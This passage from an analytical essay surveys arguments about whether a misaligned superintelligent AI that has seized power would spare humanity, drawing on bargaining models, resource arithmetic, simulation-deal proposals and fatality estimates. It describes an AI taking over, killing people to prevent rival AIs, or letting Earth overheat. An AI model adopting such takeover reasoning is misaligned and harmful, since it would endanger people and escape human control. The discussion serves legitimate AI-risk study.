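Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain, because conflict does less damage as the gap in power grows. In the model's terms, *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, so the room for a deal and the humans' share disappear. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Svarc's comparison with states. States deter one another because each can seriously damage the other, but humans might not be able to do that to a far more powerful AI.

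Other AIs might bargain on humanity's behalf. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of this, which one can illustrate by assuming that any advanced AI has a 20% chance of caring about people. If only one advanced AI exists, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. If many exist, about a fifth of them care about people, and if all of them bargain according to their strength, that fifth secures about 20% of the resources. Anyone averse to risk would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

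Cappelen and colleagues then list ways this could go wrong. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and the ones that cared about people might be weaker because making them safe had made them less capable. The others might find it easy to destroy humanity even with the friendly AIs still there, since protecting eight billion people could be much harder than killing them.

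## Would an overwhelmingly stronger AI leave humans alone?

An AI with nothing to fear or gain from humans would leave them alone only if it had some other reason to. A very weak reason might be enough, because keeping humanity alive could take less than a billionth of the resources within the AI's reach. But a strictly psychopathic AI gives human lives no weight, so it would need a selfish reason, and the ones that writers have proposed are speculative. Humans would be like the weak creatures Hume described, except that the AI would lack the compassion he expected would protect them.

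### Why fight over one small planet?

The physicist Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, saw no reason for violence between humans and AIs, because people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one planet, while AIs could expand into the whole universe. He expected AIs to leave the Earth "and never look back", as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues similarly that an AI needs energy and computing infrastructure, and could probably get better supplies of both in space.

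Tipler's comparison gives his argument little support. Millions of people live in the Rift Valley today because some stayed while others left, and an AI could likewise do both. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take other planets apart, but he does not explain why they would leave ours intact.

The amount at stake is certainly small. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,370 km at a distance *d* of about 150 million km. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

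π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Some readers objected that Arnault gives far more than that to charity, but he chooses the causes, which supports Yudkowsky's narrow point that giving depends on what the giver wants and hardly at all on their wealth. The earlier model of regions leads to the same conclusion.

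An AI with satiable preferences might never build the collectors. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. One modest AI would therefore protect people only if it also stopped more ambitious ones from appearing.

### Earth comes first

Abundance can still affect which resources an AI takes first. Suppose each of its machines would produce ten units a day on Mercury, where sunlight is more than six times as strong as on Earth, and eight on Earth. The AI would fill Mercury first and then turn to Earth. If the number of machines doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 years, so even a great deal of spare room elsewhere would not keep the AI from turning to Earth for long.

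The delay might not happen, because the AI would start on Earth and need the chips, power stations and factories here to build its first spacecraft. Other stars would be too far away to replace them. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. So even an AI that meant to leave would want Earth's industry while people depended on it.

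It could also kill people without taking anything from them directly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI covers the planet with data centres and power plants. Nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If the AI's fusion reactors released 20,000 terawatts, a thousand times what people use now, the planet would warm by roughly 10°C, even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour. An industry that started at today's level of energy use and doubled every year would reach that output in ten years.

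*But why would the AI kill us?* points out that if an AI collected most of the Sun's light in space, the Earth would freeze, so the AI could kill people without consuming their bodies.

In the same essay, Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people deliberately. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure from any future rival.

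Shulman replied in 2023 that an AI would have enough resources for several superintelligent guards for every human. If it used ten kilowatts to guard each person, a hundred times what a human body uses, guarding eight billion people would take about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output. The AI might need fewer guards if it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. However, it would have to keep guarding people for as long as they survived, while it would have to kill them only once. Shulman's figures show that an AI could easily power the guards, but an indifferent AI would use them only if that also took fewer resources than any other option.

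### How much care would be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping people physically alive would very likely delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Preserving the Earth as well would require giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might require about a trillionth.

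An AI that delayed expanding into space would lose some resources, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. If alien civilisations were also expanding, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as high as one part in a hundred million. A month's delay would lose a twelfth as much, which is less than a billionth of the reachable galaxies in either case.

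Suppose everything the AI could ever own is worth 1 to it. Let *c* be the share it would give up by sparing humanity, and let *w* be the value it places on human survival. It spares humanity if *w* > *c*. When *c* is one billionth, a *w* of ten billionths is more than enough. But when *w* is exactly zero, the AI won't spare humanity if it has to give up anything at all to do so.

Several things could make *c* much larger. During a takeover, sparing people might make the AI less likely to win. If killing most of humanity would raise its chance of success from 95% to 96%, restraint would lower that chance by 0.01, a million times the loss that a *w* of ten billionths could justify. Slight care for humans therefore protects them much better after the AI has won than while it is still fighting.

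Impatience would have a similar effect. An AI that valued each year 10% less than the year before would lose almost 0.9% of the total value by waiting a month. A selfish AI might well be impatient if it did not expect to last long. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals. Sparing people could also mean giving up a lot if several AIs were racing to expand and any that slowed down fell behind.

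### Is the indifference exactly zero?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI may well care enough to spare humanity. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources to protect any weaker agents that existed. Humans are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, so he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less. AIs also learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for seeming kind.

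Christiano also argued that a mind with many preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If an AI had 100 independent preferences and each had a 1% chance of favouring human survival, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. If each had a 0.1% chance, that chance would be about 10%. The same reasoning supports the earlier worry that at least one of an AI's many preferences would be open-ended. An AI could have both kinds of preference, and might take nearly everything but still leave the gap for the Earth.

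Soares doubts that people would like how an AI acted on slight care for them. He says he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise prefer to turn them into something it liked better. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also argues that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values.

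Two estimates of how likely an AI is to care even slightly about people differ widely, and neither is based on measurement. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including outside motives such as offers from aliens. A reader of his notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%, and thought training would produce such a motive only about 1% of the time.

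For a psychopathic AI, *w* is zero by definition, so none of Christiano's reasons apply. But the argument then depends on the difference between zero and a very small *w*, which no experiment could detect. An AI that valued human survival at ten billionths of everything it could own would lie, steal and kill for almost any advantage. Researchers would have good reason to call it psychopathic, yet it might keep humanity alive once it was securely in power.

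### Would people be useful to keep?

An AI with no concern for people could still spare them for its own benefit. Turchin (2021) addresses *Message to Any Future AI* to an unfriendly AI and argues that exterminating humanity would be against the AI's interests.

One such reason is that it might find a use for people later. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* argues that an AI which destroyed humanity and then needed it would have to use more resources to recreate people than it would have used to preserve them. A reply with nearly the same title objects that the appeal offers no mathematics to support this. The missing number is the chance that the AI will ever need people. If preserving them takes 100 units of resources and recreating them takes 5,000, preservation is worthwhile only if that chance is above 2%. Stored DNA and brain scans would reduce the resources needed to recreate people,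 so the chance would have to be higher.

An AI might also preserve humans out of curiosity. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin suggest that an expanding AI would want to know the kinds of AI that biological species tend to create, because it might meet such AIs. People would then be valuable as evidence, but each additional person would teach it less. It might learn most of what it wanted from 10,000 people, about one in every 800,000 alive today. According to the reply to the appeal, some of the arguments for preservation hold, but they wouldn't require an AI to keep anywhere near the present population.

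An AI that kept people for study would also have no reason to treat them well unless good treatment improved the results. A commenter on the appeal worried that none of its arguments would give an AI a reason to provide people with lives worth living.

### What if it meets something stronger?

A powerful AI could not be sure that it was the most powerful agent in the universe. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Turchin argued that other superintelligences might judge its trustworthiness by how it had treated the people who created it. The AI could appear reliable by sparing humans, which would take few resources. It might need millions of years to find out that no other superintelligence was watching.

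Another commenter objected that humans could not retaliate, so killing them would reveal little about how the AI would treat an equal. This objection is good if the stronger being cares only about deals between equals, but weaker if it expects to need the AI's goodwill later, when their positions might be reversed.

Sparing humans as insurance could also backfire, because a stronger AI might object to leaving alive a species that could build dangerous new rivals. Let *a* be the chance that sparing humans would save the AI from a stronger being, and *b* the chance that sparing them would provoke one. If the AI would lose everything by losing such an encounter, sparing humans is worthwhile only if *a* − *b* > *c*. When *c* is a billionth, *a* needs to exceed *b* by only slightly more than a billionth, but the AI might have no evidence about which chance is larger.

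Some aliens might care about humans and pay the AI for them. Soares suggests that an AI could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it met such a buyer. The prospect of a sale would then give the AI a reason to preserve information about people, but not to leave them alive.

### Could the AI be in a simulation?

Matolcsi proposes that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they should use some of their wealth to run many convincing simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. If an AI took over in one of these simulations, protected the people on its Earth, and changed its own code so that it could never harm them, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. An AI that harmed them could expect at most a computer to run on.

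An AI that had just taken over would not know whether its world was one of these simulations. Suppose it wanted as many planets as possible and thought the chance that it was in a simulation was *s*. Sparing humans would gain it ten planets if it was in a simulation and lose it one planet if it was not. It should therefore spare them if 10*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/11. A larger reward would lower this threshold.

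The proposal may work better on an AI that wants only to survive, because one extra planet would mean very little to it. Matolcsi would offer this kind of AI a 50% chance of survival if it protected people and at most 25% if it refused. If *s* is 1% and refusing would leave the AI with the full 25%, sparing people would be the better choice as long as their survival in the real world raised the AI's risk of destruction by less than about a quarter of a percentage point. *Alignment by default* similarly argues, on purely selfish grounds, that a very small chance of being in a simulation should be enough for an AI to spare people, because it would give up so little by doing so.

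Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. He also thinks humanity may be so far from success that hardly any civilisation like ours could offer such a reward. If success required 75 coin flips to land the right way, the odds would be about one in 4 × 10²², and the few civilisations that succeeded would not have the resources to reward all the AIs of those that failed. Matolcsi replies that the offer could come from any civilisation roughly like ours, including more competent ones, and that successful civilisations could run more simulations if success were rare.

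There might also be too many possible simulators for an AI to please. Miller and Turchin imagine a simulator that is itself a paperclip maximiser and studies newly built AIs to prepare for meeting others. It might not want people to survive. Matolcsi accepts that an AI could become too uncertain about the simulators' wishes to act on them, though he thinks this unlikely. He also accepts that an AI might not take the idea seriously, just as many shrewd people wouldn't.

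Matolcsi grants that a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats, but says his proposal is not a threat, since AIs that refuse could still have a safe retirement. This is hard to reconcile with his terms, under which an AI that wants only to survive would face at least a 75% chance of being switched off. He also concedes that a promised reward would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of taking over.

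### Alive but not in control

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that otherwise about 35% of people would die on average. Expected deaths would therefore be about half of humanity. These figures cover AIs with a range of motives. If an AI had no motive of its own and no outside incentive to keep people alive, he expects everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

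In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin says an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, and he puts expected deaths after an AI takeover at 89%. He argues that people would fight back if an AI began to boil the oceans, so it would either lose or exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His argument applies to an AI that people can still hurt, but an overwhelmingly stronger one could ignore their resistance and keep as many of them alive as it liked.

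An AI that spared humanity might leave people on a habitable Earth, or destroy the biosphere and keep them in shelters, which Greenblatt thinks would take fewer resources. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* includes a "zookeeper" scenario, in which AIs keep some people alive and care for them to some extent. In each case humanity would be disempowered, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats as a plausible reason to call a takeover an ethical catastrophe. The table shows how each reason for sparing people would affect these outcomes.

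| Reason | Extinction | Confinement to a reserve | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources in space | Later, but hardly less likely | Later, but hardly less likely | Little effect |
| Slight care | Much less likely once the AI has won | Possible if the care is very slight | Little effect |
| Later use or curiosity | Less likely, unless records are enough | More likely | No effect |
| Insurance against stronger beings | Perhaps less likely | Depends on what those beings want | Little effect |
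| Possible simulation | Less likely if the AI believes it | Less likely, because the reward is for leaving people free | Usually little effect |

The exception in the last row is an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task. Matolcsi would ask it to build a successor that shared human values, with a safeguard for its own survival, and then hand over power. In return, the simulators would guarantee that it survived or finished its task. If a psychopathic AI of this kind took the offer seriously, it might give humans back control of their future without caring what they did with it.
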